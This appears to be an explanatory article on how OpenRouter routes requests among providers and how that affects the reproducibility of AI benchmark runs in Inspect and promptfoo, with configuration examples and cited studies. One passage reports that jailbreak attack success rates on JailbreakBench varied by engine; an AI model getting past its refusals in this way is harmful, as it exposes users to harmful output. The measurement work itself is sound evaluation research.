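# OpenRouter in AI evaluation and safety research

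## What OpenRouter is and how it chooses who answers a request

OpenRouter is a commercial service that gives programs access to several hundred AI models through a single application programming interface (API), the agreed form in which one program sends requests to another. With one account and prepaid credit, a customer can send the same question to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and many smaller developers. OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model, then sends the company's answer back to the customer.

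This suits people who test AI systems, since much of their work is giving the same questions to many models. But several companies may run the same model, each in its own way, and OpenRouter normally chooses among them separately for each question. A score that a researcher reports under the model's name then describes the output of whichever companies answered.

### The company, its fees and the alternatives

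OpenRouter started in early 2023. By August 2026, the company reported having 90 staff and more than 10 million developers and companies as users (OpenRouter, 2026). It was processing over 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The company listed more than 400 models in that announcement and more than 500, run by more than 80 companies, on its home page in early September.

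The 19 August announcement also disclosed that the payments company Stripe would buy OpenRouter. The companies gave no price, but Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cited reports of $7.5 billion in the New York Times and more than $8 billion in Axios. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion in May, according to SiliconANGLE. Stripe (2026) announced on 10 November that it had completed the purchase.

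OpenRouter promised users that the product would stay the same under Stripe and that routing would continue to serve their interests. Most customers want cheap, quick and dependable answers. Experimenters also want the same set-up for every question, and they have to request it explicitly.

OpenRouter states that it adds no markup to what the company running the model charges. It makes money by charging a fee when customers buy credit. OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists this fee as 5.5% on the Standard plan and 8% on the Business plan, so a Standard customer pays $55 on top of $1,000 of credit. The fee can be proportionally higher on small purchases because OpenRouter set a minimum of $0.80 in *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025), which is 16% of a $5 order. The free plan offers more than 25 models, but it allows only 50 requests a day and does not let users choose preferred vendors, so it is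 of little use for a benchmark of several hundred questions.

A researcher who wants to compare twenty models from eight developers could instead open eight separate accounts. This avoids OpenRouter's fee, and the researcher knows whose machines are answering, but it means managing eight keys and eight bills, and often handling small differences in how each API expects a request to look. Customers can also keep their own accounts and route requests through OpenRouter with their own keys. OpenRouter charges no fee on the first $25,000 of this usage each month, measured at list prices, and 5% on usage above that, so a laboratory with $40,000 of usage in a month would pay OpenRouter $750.

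The other option is to rent machines and run the model oneself. This works only for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Closed models stay with their developers and the developers' cloud partners. Rented machines are billed by the hour even when idle, and a large model needs several expensive processors at once. Someone must also install and maintain an inference engine, the software that runs a trained model. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, a post on OpenRouter's blog, described how hard this can be with a new model. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, had changes ready for two engines, vLLM and SGLang, on the day of release, but getting things right still took weeks of further work.

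A researcher who rents hardware controls the weights, the numerical precision and the version of the engine, and can run the same set-up again a year later. For a survey that asks many models a modest number of questions each, OpenRouter's 5.5% fee is cheaper than the engineering. For a long study of one open-weight model, or a study that must be exactly repeatable, renting can easily be the better choice.

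### What stands behind a model name

The provider is the company that runs the model on its machines and answers the request. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) draws on running an AI assistant that had handled some 18 million messages, about a third of them on open models through OpenRouter. Moustafa wrote that a request for `deepseek/deepseek-v4-flash` goes to one of roughly 20 providers. Each chooses the precision at which it runs the weights and uses its own optimizations and its own code for interpreting the model's output, and their benchmark scores differ. Closed models can also have more than one provider, though far fewer than open models do. OpenRouter's home page illustrates routing with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic, Google and Amazon all serve.

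A model's precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter, determines how much memory it needs. Developers mostly train and run language models at 16 bits, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes. Quantization rounds the parameters so they can be stored with fewer bits. The same model needs about 70 gigabytes at 8 bits and about 35 at 4 bits, so a provider can run it on fewer or cheaper processors, but the rounding loses information. According to OpenRouter's current documentation, *Provider Routing*, quantized models may perform worse on certain prompts, depending on the method.

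One provider may offer the same model through several endpoints, each with its own precision, region, limits and price. DeepInfra, for example, has at least two endpoints for Google's Gemma 4 31B, an 8-bit one (`deepinfra/fp8`) and one labeled "turbo" (`deepinfra/turbo`). The model name alone therefore does not identify which endpoint answers a request.

### From model name to answer

Suppose a researcher's program sends a question to `google/gemma-4-31b-it` without specifying a provider. OpenRouter first selects the endpoints that can handle the request. If the program sets a maximum length for the answer, OpenRouter considers only providers that support answers of that length. If the request includes tools (programs the model can call, such as a database search), OpenRouter tries to use only providers known to support them.

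OpenRouter then compares the remaining providers on measurements from recent traffic:

- the effective price, meaning what the provider really charges given its usual mix of input and output and its reuse of stored computation;
- throughput, the number of output tokens per second;
- the wait before the first token arrives;
- how often the provider turns requests away because it is out of capacity;
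- how often requests fail through the provider's fault;
- how often the model's tool calls, its structured requests to use a tool, come back well formed.

OpenRouter uses these to work out each provider's share of traffic. Providers close to the best get most of it, and those far behind keep a small share so that OpenRouter can detect if they improve. A provider with far more errors or refusals than its peers gets no traffic until it recovers. OpenRouter then picks one provider at random, weighted by these shares, and sends it the request. If the request fails, OpenRouter draws again from the remaining providers. This is called provider fallback and is on by default.

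Running a benchmark of 500 separate questions is something like making 500 random draws from the available providers, and each provider's share of requests can change within minutes. Sending thousands of questions at once may reach more providers than sending them slowly, because OpenRouter estimates how much load each provider can take and sends the excess elsewhere. In a conversation, follow-up requests stay with the same provider as long as it still has the stored computation for the earlier part of the exchange (the prompt cache), but after a long pause the next turn can go to a different provider.

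### How the rule has changed

The present rule is recent. As late as May 2026, OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* documented a simpler one that depended mainly on price. OpenRouter set aside providers with significant outages in the previous 30 seconds, looked at the cheapest of the stable ones, and drew one with a weight equal to the inverse square of its price. In symbols, a provider with price *p* had weight 1/*p*², and its share was that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For three stable providers this gives:

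| Provider | Price per million tokens | Weight (1/*p*²) | Share of first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 1 | about 73% |
| B | $2 | 0.25 | about 18% |
| C | $3 | 0.11 | about 8% |

OpenRouter's own example used the same prices but supposed that B had recently had outages. B was then tried only if the others failed, and A was nine times as likely as C to get the request first.

What this does to a score is simple arithmetic. The expected score is the average of the providers' scores, with each provider counting in proportion to its share. Imagine that A's endpoint gets 70% of a benchmark right while B and C get 80%. Under the price rule, with all three stable, the expected score is about 72.7%. If a new rule then gave each provider a third of the traffic, it would rise to 76.7%, although nobody had touched the model or the researcher's code. (These accuracies are invented; the size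 of real differences is a separate matter.)

OpenRouter has changed the mix in this way more than once. In March 2026 it stopped routing requests with tools mainly by price. Oliva said it now re-evaluated providers about every five minutes on speed, tool-call quality and benchmark scores, and ranked the outliers last. After the switch, DeepSeek V3.2's score on a test of airline customer service rose from 69% to 74%, which Oliva described as well outside the noise. These figures come from the company promoting the feature, but they directly measure how a routing change can affect a benchmark result. The current rule, with its six measurements, extends this approach to requests without tools.

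Prices also change. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the listed prices of 421 paid models every day from 22 August to 19 November 2026 and counted 732 changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. The median change was 21%. Under the inverse-square rule, a price cut of that size would have multiplied a provider's weight by 1.6. Price now has less influence because it is one of six measurements. Three quarters of the models never changed price, and only 6% of the closed ones did, so this source of drift mostly affects open-weight models.

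The change can even come from outside OpenRouter. Hugging Face, which hosts the main public library of open-weight models, runs a service called Inference Providers that passes requests to outside companies. Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* on 16 November that the service had switched from its own router to OpenRouter's for language models. An experiment run through Hugging Face in October may therefore reach a different mix of providers when the same code is rerun in December.

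### Settings that fix the provider

A researcher can override the default with a `provider` block in the request, and evaluation frameworks such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect can pass the same settings. The block also has options for data retention. Five settings matter most for an experiment, and several of them do less than their names suggest.

The `order` setting takes a list of providers, which OpenRouter tries in sequence. If all of them are unavailable, OpenRouter tries providers that the researcher didn't list. To prevent this, the researcher must also set `allow_fallbacks` to false, and the request then fails if all the listed providers fail. If the researcher sets `allow_fallbacks` to false without naming a provider, each request goes only to the provider that ranks first at that moment, which may change from one request to the next.

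`only` lists the permitted providers. If two or more of them can serve the model, default routing picks among them with the same random draw as before. If the customer's account also has a list of permitted providers, a provider must now appear on both lists, and OpenRouter returns an error if none qualifies. In November 2025, OpenRouter's documentation described the two lists as merged, so the effect of the setting appears to have changed for existing code.

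The `quantizations` setting limits requests to endpoints that run the model at given precisions, such as `fp8` for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Several providers may offer the model at the same precision, so the setting doesn't determine which company answers. `unknown` is also a permitted value, so researchers can't assume that every endpoint states its precision.

When the fifth setting, `require_parameters`, is true, OpenRouter sends a request only to providers that support every parameter in it. Common parameters include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the seed, which is meant to make that randomness repeatable. By default, OpenRouter can send a request to a provider that does not support one of its parameters, and the provider ignores that parameter. A researcher who sends a seed may therefore get repeatable sampling from one provider but not from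 another in the same run.

Even without this setting, if a request specifies tools, an output format or verbosity, OpenRouter uses only providers that support that parameter. If the model has no such provider, the request goes ahead without the parameter. If a request to an Anthropic model asks for strict checking of tool calls but lacks a particular extra header, OpenRouter itself removes that instruction and routes the request normally.

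Names are a further trap. A plain provider name matches all of that provider's eligible endpoints, so `deepinfra` covers both the 8-bit and the turbo version of Gemma, and `google-vertex` covers every region in which Google's cloud service offers a model. Even `baseten/fp4`, which looks exact, matches that 4-bit version in every region, and a researcher who wants the American one has to write `baseten/fp4/us`. OpenRouter's website shows the full name of each endpoint on the model's page. The following request body pins one endpoint:

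```json
{
  "model": "google/gemma-4-31b-it",
  "input": "At what temperature does ethanol boil?",
  "temperature": 0,
  "provider": {
    "order": ["deepinfra/fp8"],
    "allow_fallbacks": false,
    "require_parameters": true
  }
}
```

This request fails unless DeepInfra's 8-bit endpoint answers it with the temperature applied. Failure is usually better for an experiment, because a missing answer shows up in the log and the researcher can retry later, whereas an answer from a substitute endpoint looks like any other data point.

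Account settings can also affect the route when the request leaves the choice open. Customers can set their account to prefer the cheapest or fastest provider, which turns off default routing, and OpenRouter prioritizes providers for which the customer has supplied a key. Two researchers running identical code can therefore reach different providers. Setting an explicit `order` removes most of that variation, which is a good reason to specify the endpoint in published code.

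An exact endpoint name can specify the provider, the precision or other variant, the region and the level of service, but not the inference engine or its version. If DeepInfra updated its engine between two runs of the request above, the name `deepinfra/fp8` would stay the same.

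## Running evaluations through OpenRouter with Inspect and other frameworks

Researchers usually use an evaluation framework instead of writing request bodies by hand. The framework sends test items to a model, grades the answers and saves a record of the run. Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Meridian Labs, which develops evaluation software.

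A test in Inspect, called a task, consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions, usually with reference answers. The solver gets answers from the model, for example by sending each question once or by running an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades the result. An example task from UK AISI sends each factual question in the SimpleQA benchmark once and has a model compare the free-form answer with the reference. Inspect writes the questions, answers, scores and settings to a log file.

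None of this depends on which model is under test, so the researcher can change the model on the command line:

```bash
inspect eval simpleqa.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval simpleqa.py --model openrouter/openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval simpleqa.py --model openrouter/deepseek/deepseek-v3.2
```

The first command sends the questions directly to OpenAI. The second sends them to the same model through OpenRouter, and the third tests a DeepSeek model with the same OpenRouter key. Passing a comma-separated list of model names evaluates them all in one command.

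According to UK AISI's *Using Models*, the model under test grades its own answers unless the researcher assigns another model to the grader role. With that default, a survey of twenty models would have twenty graders. A single assigned grader reached through OpenRouter needs its own provider settings, because its provider can vary from item to item, as the tested model's can.

### What the OpenRouter options change

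UK AISI's *Model Providers* documents four arguments that users can pass to the OpenRouter interface with `-M`. The most useful is `provider`, which sends OpenRouter the same routing settings that a hand-written request would contain. UK AISI's example sets only the precision, to 8-bit integers.

The `models` setting lists substitute models. OpenRouter tries them in order if the main model returns an error, according to Pydantic, whose Python library for building AI agents has the same setting. This keeps a chatbot running but can make a benchmark result misleading. UK AISI's example lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MythoMax 13B, a small open-weight model, and a score that combined their answers would not accurately describe either model. The substitution is even more harmful in a test of refusals.

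The `transforms` argument accepts one value, `middle-out`, which shortens an overlong prompt by cutting material from the middle. Pydantic describes it as intended for models with limited context windows (the amount of text they can take in). The model may then answer a question about a document without having received the relevant page. OpenRouter makes the cut after Inspect has sent the request, so the log still contains the full prompt. If `middle-out` is off, an overlong prompt produces an error or a recorded stop, so the researcher can see that the item did not fit. For a test of long-document reading or a long agent run, it is better to leave it off and count the items that didn't fit.

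Setting `reasoning_enabled` to false turns off the text that some models generate to work through a problem before answering. This can be a valid experimental condition, but scores with and without reasoning should be in separate table columns.

Inspect can also emulate tool calls for models whose API doesn't support them. It describes each tool in the prompt inside an XML tag, asks the model to put its calls inside another XML tag, and then extracts the calls from the model's output. UK AISI warns that emulation works better with some models than others, that complex tools make it harder, and that native tool calls are generally better where they exist.

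When tool calls are emulated, an agent's score therefore partly measures whether the model can keep to an unfamiliar format. If one model uses emulation and another uses native tool calls, some of the gap between their scores may come from the format. Emulation probably also changes the routing, because OpenRouter receives what looks like an ordinary text request and so would not prioritize providers that support tools.

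### The session header and what it does to the statistics

An agent may call the model fifty times for one test item, sending the whole conversation so far each time. Prompt caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but only if the next request reaches the same provider. Since version 0.3.262, dated 2 September in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect has sent a session identifier with every OpenRouter request, in the `x-session-id` header. This is the running item's unique identifier, so it is the same for every turn of that item.

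When a request header includes a session identifier, OpenRouter tries to keep the session with one provider from the first successful request. Otherwise, it waits until it has seen a provider reuse stored text, so the opening turns of an item could go to different providers. Even with the header, OpenRouter moves the session to the next-best provider if the first becomes unavailable.

The header doesn't affect which provider answers in a test that sends each question once. In agent tests, it moves provider differences from within items to between them, so one provider may handle all fifty turns of item 12 and another all fifty turns of item 13. Repeated runs of the same item can also go to different providers, since Inspect gives each run its own identifier. A researcher who repeats an item ten times to measure a model's variability may therefore be measuring, in part, variation among its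 providers.

These differences are hard to see in the results. Suppose an item goes to provider *j* with probability *w*ⱼ, and that provider answers a proportion *p*ⱼ of items correctly. If *p̄* is the expected score, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is

Var = Σ *w*ⱼ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) + Σ *w*ⱼ(*p*ⱼ − *p̄*)²

The first sum is the variation in right and wrong answers within each provider, and the second comes from differences between providers. With the invented accuracies used earlier (70% for provider A, 80% for B and C) and 73% of the traffic going to A, as under the old price rule, the first sum is about 0.197 and the second about 0.002. Provider differences then account for 1% of the variance, which is too little to notice by looking at the scatter of answers.

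Changes in the providers' traffic shares matter much more for the average. With 500 items, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, which includes the effect of random routing as long as the shares stay the same. If the shares became equal before a rerun, the average would rise by 4 points, twice the standard error. The error bar only covers the variation from redrawing items and providers from the same mix, and a reader who reruns the test next month gets a different mix.

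Routing can also bias a comparison within one run. If only some providers accept very long prompts, the long items go to those providers, and any problem with their service looks like the model's weakness on long documents. Running one prompt version in the morning and another in the afternoon creates a similar bias if each provider's share of requests changes during the day. Mixing the two versions in one run would reduce that bias, while pinning the provider removes the cause in both cases.

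### Pinning a run

This is UK AISI's documented setting for pinning, here in a full command:

```bash
inspect eval simpleqa.py --model openrouter/anthropic/claude-opus-5 \
  -M provider='{"order":["anthropic"],"allow_fallbacks":false}'
```

With this pin, the session header has nothing left to decide, since an explicit order takes priority over it.

The `-M` settings apply to every model in a comma-separated list, so this pin would make a DeepSeek model in the same command fail. Inspect's `--model-spec` option gives each model its own settings. It can also run one model on two endpoints, which is a direct way to check whether the choice matters for a particular test:

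```bash
inspect eval simpleqa.py \
  --model-spec '{model: openrouter/google/gemma-4-31b-it,
    model_args: {provider: {order: [deepinfra/fp8], allow_fallbacks: false}}}' \
  --model-spec '{model: openrouter/google/gemma-4-31b-it,
    model_args: {provider: {order: [deepinfra/turbo], allow_fallbacks: false}}}' \
  --model-role grader=openai/gpt-6-luna
```

The common grader matters here, because otherwise each endpoint would grade its own answers.

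Pinning makes a run more fragile. By default, Inspect ends a task at the first item that fails with an error, so a long outage at the pinned provider can stop the whole run. The `inspect eval-retry` command can resume the run later and, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, keeps the items already completed. If an unpinned run is resumed on another day, the remaining items could come from a different mix of providers than the earlier ones.

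### What the log keeps

Inspect's log records the model name, the model arguments, any custom API address and the versions of installed software packages. A provider pin is a model argument, so the log shows what the researcher requested. If the pin names one endpoint and turns off provider fallback, that is enough to identify the provider. Unpinned runs are harder to reconstruct because the run and item fields listed in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* don't include one for the provider that answered.

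The provider's name may still be in the raw responses, since OpenRouter normally includes it. But by default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. In a run of 500 questions, almost all the answers will therefore have no recorded provider. Adding `--log-model-api` makes Inspect save every call. This makes the log files larger, but Inspect has stored repeated messages only once since version 0.3.206, and UK AISI has seen tenfold reductions in file size on typical agent benchmarks.

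Inspect always logs each response's identifier, which a researcher can use to ask OpenRouter about a specific request. Someone who forgot to save the responses could use the identifiers to find out which provider answered, but this would be tedious for thousands of requests and would only work if OpenRouter still had the records. Saving the responses during the run is much easier.

A per-item field also records model fallbacks. UK AISI documents it for a feature of Anthropic's own API that passes refused requests to another Claude model. For requests that use OpenRouter's `models` list, an empty field doesn't prove that only one model answered, so researchers should also check the raw responses.

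Even a saved request may differ slightly from what OpenRouter received. For Anthropic models, Inspect marks which parts of the prompt the provider should store for reuse, but it adds these markers after logging the request, just before sending it. The markers don't change the wording of the prompt, so they shouldn't affect the answer. They do affect the cost, because Anthropic charges about 1.25 times the normal price for text it stores. The extra charge is wasted in a test that sends each prompt once, and `--cache-prompt=false` turns the markers off. To find out whether caching worked, the researcher has to check the token counts for stored and reused text.

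### Other routes within Inspect

Inspect can send the same task to a model without OpenRouter. For a closed model, the simplest alternative is the developer's own API. Inspect sends requests for `anthropic/claude-opus-5` to Anthropic, and requests for names that begin with `anthropic/bedrock/` or `anthropic/vertex/` to Amazon's or Google's cloud, so the model name in the log shows which company handled the request.

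Those platforms can differ in ways that affect agent tests. UK AISI notes that Anthropic offers its newer computer-use tools only on its own API and Google's Vertex, so a Claude model on Amazon's Bedrock uses an older tool. A direct connection also makes some limits visible. Anthropic's API now rejects temperature settings, so researchers cannot test Claude at temperature 0 there, and Inspect's direct interface warns them when it drops the setting.

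The interface can change the input a model receives. In agent tasks, that input often includes the model's earlier reasoning. Until mid-September 2026, Inspect returned Gemini's earlier reasoning through OpenRouter as text inside a tag, and some of it leaked into the model's visible answers. Version 0.3.264, which the UK AISI changelog dates to 16 September, replaced the text with a structured record and an encrypted signature, so Gemini no longer receives its earlier reasoning in readable form on later turns. Runs from August and October could therefore give Gemini different input even with the same model, provider and task, so the package versions in the log are worth checking.

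For an open-weight model, Inspect has direct interfaces to several hosting companies, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. These settle which company answers without a routing block, though the researcher needs an account with each one. Inspect also supports Hugging Face Inference Providers. Now that Hugging Face routes language-model requests through OpenRouter, this mostly adds another company between the researcher and the same pool of providers. (Inspect's `hf/` prefix is something else: it runs a downloaded model on the researcher's own machine.)

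LiteLLM is gateway software that a laboratory can run itself, so that its staff share one address and one set of keys. The operator writes a configuration file that links each model name to an actual model and account. Because the operator chooses the names, `litellm-proxy/claude-sonnet-5` could refer to any model. Inspect queries the gateway to find out which model the name refers to, but a paper's readers can't, so researchers would need to publish the configuration with their results.

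LiteLLM limits Claude's answers to 4,096 tokens by default. Inspect's LiteLLM interface, new in September 2026, raises the limit to at least 32,000 to match the direct Anthropic interface. Under the lower limit, a long proof or program could fail because the answer was cut off.

### Promptfoo

Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing prompts and AI applications, identifies OpenRouter models in its configuration file by the prefix `openrouter:`. Promptfoo's *OpenRouter* documents a setting called `showThinking`, which is on by default and includes the reasoning of models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the output before the answer. A check that the output contains a certain word can then pass even if the word appears only in the reasoning, where the model considered and rejected it. Setting `showThinking` to false prevents this.

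Promptfoo also separates refusals from technical failures. If OpenRouter explicitly marks an error as a refusal or a content-policy block, promptfoo records a refusal and keeps any partial output. Other provider errors remain errors in the evaluation. Promptfoo adds only billing details from OpenRouter to each successful result: the charge to the account, the reported upstream cost and whether the customer used their own key. These details don't include the provider's name, so pinning the provider in the configuration is again the safest way to record which one answered.

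## How much results change with the provider, and what reduces the problem

The most direct test of OpenRouter's repeatability comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label large text collections. They often follow the advice to choose an open-weight model and set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable next token, so it should give the same output for the same input. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested this advice in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* by having models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. They used eight models and 33 providers through OpenRouter, plus five model set-ups on their own hardware, and collected about a million classifications.

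On the researchers' own hardware, the results were perfectly repeatable. Through OpenRouter, only 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label all 100 times, depending on the model. Switching between providers explains only part of this. For five of the eight models, most of the variation came from the same provider giving the same sentence different labels.

Requiring 100 identical labels is a strict test, though. If each classification had a 1.3% chance of differing from the sentence's usual label, only about 27% of sentences would keep the same label through all 100 repeats. The lowest figure is therefore compatible with labels that are nearly always the same, and an average over thousands of sentences might hardly change. The instability matters more to someone who publishes individual labels or studies a few unusual sentences.

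### OpenRouter's scores for each provider

Benchmark scores show whether such differences average out. OpenRouter regularly runs two tests on each provider's endpoints for selected models. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In τ²-Bench Airline, the model acts as an airline support agent, using tools to search flights and change bookings for a simulated customer. According to OpenRouter's documentation, each run sends all its requests to one endpoint and by default consists of ten passes through GPQA at temperature 0.5 or one pass through the airline tasks at temperature 0. OpenRouter then combines the runs from the past 32 days.

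Moustafa recorded the scores of 32 providers of DeepSeek V4 Flash on 7 September 2026. These are seven of them, with the precision each one declared:

| Provider | GPQA Diamond | Airline test | Declared precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (the developer) | 90.2% | 81.3% | none given |
| SiliconFlow | 90.0% | 75.4% | 8-bit |
| Reka AI | 89.1% | 75.4% | 4-bit |
| Morph | 85.8% | 74.9% | 16-bit |
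| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% | none given |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% | 4-bit |
| OpenInference | 70.5% | 70.8% | 8-bit |

On GPQA, 28 of the 32 providers scored between 84% and 90%, and the other four scored between 70% and 76%. On the airline test, 29 scored between 70% and 78%, DeepSeek scored higher, and Nebius and DigitalOcean scored lower. Most choices of provider would change a result by a few points, but some would lower it by 15 or 20.

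A provider can do badly on one test or model and better on another, so it is hard to predict which provider will give poor results. Sail Research scored near the bottom on GPQA but had a typical score on the airline test. DigitalOcean did badly on DeepSeek's model but had the second-best GPQA score for GLM 5.3 Flash, at 89.6%, compared with 50.7% for Sail Research.

Small gaps on the airline test mean little. OpenRouter accepts a score based on as few as 45 tasks, for which the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points at a score of 75%. The grading is also crude. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* explains that an automatic checker compares the final booking database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for required strings. An agent that says "$23,552.50" fails if the required string is "23553". When the right response is to refuse a request, an agent passes by doing nothing,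 so even an endpoint with broken tool calls can score some points.

OpenRouter's newer leaderboards also give the standard deviation between runs for many models, normally under default routing. In OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond*, dated 20 November, it is usually below 3 points but exceeds 13 for two models. A changing mix of providers that perform differently could cause such a large spread, as could a single endpoint with inconsistent results.

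OpenRouter uses these benchmarks to move low-scoring providers down the order, but by default only for requests that include tools. Its threshold is two standard deviations below the median score from roughly the first three weeks of testing a model. One of the two benchmarks consists of plain science questions, but researchers who ask such questions without tools don't get this routing by default. Oliva says they can opt in.

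### Comparison with a reference copy

Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ran models' official weights on its own machines with each developer's recommended set-up, then compared providers' endpoints with that reference. It needed the reference because comparing providers with each other doesn't show which of them runs the model correctly. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, some endpoints scored 22% on a tool-calling test where the reference scored 37%. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest limits on answer length got half the reference score or less on a set of hard reasoning questions, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning.

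The tests show larger differences between providers than an average user would notice. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes a tool-calling set that leaves out categories that are less useful for telling endpoints apart and gives extra weight to the hardest ones. For research on agents, however, those hard cases may be the ones that matter.

Waiting a month or two after a model's release is sensible for question-answering tests, but it is less of a safeguard for tests of agents. OpenRouter has argued that differences between providers are largely a problem of new models. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) showed that providers of gpt-oss-120b differed a lot six days after its release and much less by the following month, as they improved their set-ups. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, likewise found in *Why benchmarking is hard* that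 provider bugs and instability were the largest source of evaluation errors and affected newer models most. But the 22% scores come from August 2026, a year after gpt-oss-120b came out. This may be because, in Clark's data, providers differed considerably more in how often and how accurately their models called tools than standard benchmarks implied.

### Why the same weights give different answers

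OpenRouter lets users filter providers by quantization, an obvious possible cause of differences in results. Moustafa used an 8-bit filter for a month, then compared benchmark scores with the declared precisions and concluded that precision was a bad proxy for quality. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the median 4-bit provider scored only about one point below the median 8-bit provider on each test, while scores among the 8-bit providers varied by almost 20 points on GPQA. The only 16-bit provider scored below four of the five 4-bit providers on GPQA. Ten of the 27 providers in the comparison, including DeepSeek, declared no precision.

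In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran a safety experiment on DeepSeek R1 with a different provider. The average illegibility score of the model's reasoning fell from 4.30 to 2.30, although both providers apparently used 8-bit weights.

Some endpoints also ignore part of the request. Moustafa pinned each provider of V4 Flash and sent one prompt three times each at low, high and maximum reasoning effort. Most providers produced more reasoning at higher settings, but DigitalOcean, GMI Cloud, Mancer and Venice showed no clear increase. In a test with three simple images, two providers of MiniMax M3 reported success even though the model replied that it had received no image. A benchmark would count those replies as the model's errors.

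The inference engine can change results even when everything else is the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on five engines and compared the results with those from Hugging Face's Transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts, 16-bit precision and processor fixed, set the temperature to zero, and averaged over twelve seeds. The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for a small DeepSeek reasoning model that got 78.5% of school math problems right with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular engine for running models on one's own computer. Across all 20 pairs of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst engine was about 3.3 points.

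Much of the largest gap came from defaults that a user can correct:

- **An added start token.** Ollama inserted an extra marker at the beginning of the prompt, even when told to pass it on unchanged. Removing it raised the DeepSeek model's math score by 7.4 points.
- **A repetition penalty.** Ollama made tokens that had already appeared less likely to appear again, which is harmful when a calculation has to repeat the same numbers. Turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points.

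Numerical drift is harder to remove. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Engines split up and order their calculations differently to save time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

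Pape and colleagues found that these effects had no consistent direction. Turning off the reuse of stored prompt computation raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points (seven questions) with Ollama and lowered it by one question with another engine, llama.cpp. Individual answers can also change more than the average score does. On the math problems, Ollama and Transformers gave different answers to 27% of the questions, while their scores differed by 16.6 points.

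The engine also affected safety results. JailbreakBench is a set of harmful requests used to test whether attacks can get past a model's refusals. The attack success rate for the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every engine.

Pape and colleagues did not test routers or commercial providers, so 16.6 points is not an estimate of how much OpenRouter changes a score. Clark describes OpenRouter's providers as working with vLLM and SGLang, and the DeepSeek model's math scores on those engines were 78.3% and 78.2%. But Pape and colleagues formatted every prompt themselves and sent requests one at a time, while commercial providers use their own code to format prompts and read tool calls, and process many customers' requests together.

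That last practice may explain some of the variation that Higton and colleagues found within providers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number of requests in a batch, the number of processors and the processor version can all change a model's answers, even when the model always picks the most probable token. Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests to the provider at that moment, and researchers can't control it through their request settings.

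### How traffic shares change a score

The expected score is the average of the providers' scores, weighted by their shares of the traffic. In OpenRouter's benchmarks, V4 Flash has an airline score of 81.3% when served by DeepSeek and 58.4% when served by DigitalOcean. If these were the only two providers and DeepSeek got 80% of the traffic, the expected score would be 76.7%. With a 50/50 split, it would fall to 69.9%, even though the model is the same.

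The same change would lower the GPQA score from 87.2% to 82.8%. On 198 questions, the standard error at 87.2% is about 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 82.6% to 91.9%. The second score is just inside that interval, so a reader would probably attribute the drop to chance. A test with 2,000 questions would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points but not the shift itself, so the drop would be statistically significant even though the model had not changed.

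These shares are hypothetical, and the example uses two very unequal providers. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page for V4 Flash showed traffic spread over about 25 endpoints, with the largest handling 22.3% of the tokens. If an endpoint of that size scored 15 points below the others, it would lower the average by 3.3 points, which is a more realistic figure for a popular model with many providers. However, the token totals include customers who chose their provider, so default requests may be split differently. When a model has only two or three providers, one low-scoring provider can lower the average more.

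### What pinning fixes and what it leaves

Pinning removes this problem because one endpoint then serves every request. It also keeps routing changes from biasing a comparison between two prompts, which is the best reason to pin in any experiment that reports a difference between conditions.

Pinning the provider doesn't make answers fully repeatable. Higton and colleagues found that most of the variation in five models occurred within providers, so pinning would not have removed it.

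Pinning a provider also does not make the answers correct. Pinning V4 Flash to DigitalOcean in September would have given a stable score, but one more than 20 points below DeepSeek's own score on the airline test. So the researcher needs a reason for choosing an endpoint, such as a good score on a similar task or agreement with a reference copy. Pape and colleagues recommend fixing the set-up before the evaluation, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick the set-up that makes the result look best.

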